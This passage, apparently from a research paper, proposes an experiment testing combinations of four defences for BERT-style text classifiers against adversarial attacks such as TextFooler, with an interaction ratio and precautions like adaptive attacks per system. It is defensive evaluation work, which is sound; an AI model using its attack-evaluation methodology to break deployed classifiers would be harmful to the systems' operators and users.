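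A good first test would try every combination of four defences from different families: training on attacked texts, post-training quantization, a detector that repairs flagged texts, and averaging over masked copies. Each can be on or off, which gives 16 systems. Only the first and last need new training, so repeating the test with five random starts would require 20 trained models and 80 systems to attack.

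FreeLB++ would be an obvious alternative for the training part because it scored highly in Li and colleagues' comparison. But Moon and colleagues left it out of their tests because users of its code had reported problems reproducing the results, so researchers would have to resolve those problems first.

For any two defences A and B, researchers could then compare attack success rates with this ratio:

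R = (success with both × success with neither) / (success with A × success with B)

R is 1 if the defences reduce attacks independently. A higher value means their protection overlaps, and a lower value means they reinforce each other. For Raina and colleagues' attacked texts and raised temperature under TextFooler, R is about 1.06. This could mean near independence or complete overlap, because each method alone removed so few attacks that even complete overlap would give only 1.06 to 1.14.

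The experiment would need several precautions:

1. **Attack each complete system afresh**, following the earlier recommendations for a credible evaluation. Repeat queries to average out any randomness, and include an attack designed for the particular combination.
2. **Use the same texts for every system, and record which ones fail.** Two systems that are both 60% accurate under attack could fail on the same texts or on almost entirely different ones, and the totals would not show which.
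3. **Test both orders when two defences change the weights.** Quantization before further training is a different system from quantization after it.
4. **Test enough texts.** With 1,000 separate texts per system and accuracy near 40%, the margin of error on an interaction between two defences is about six percentage points. With 10,000 it is about two. Using the same texts throughout should narrow both.
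5. **Measure clean accuracy on the full test set**, along with the time per prediction, because a part that adds half a point of robustness may double the cost.

The results should include topic classification, short reviews and inference, since the same combination can behave very differently across them. For each added part, the break-even attack rate should compare the system with and without that part. Comparing only the full system with undefended BERT could miss several defences that make the system worse, if one strong defence outweighs them.
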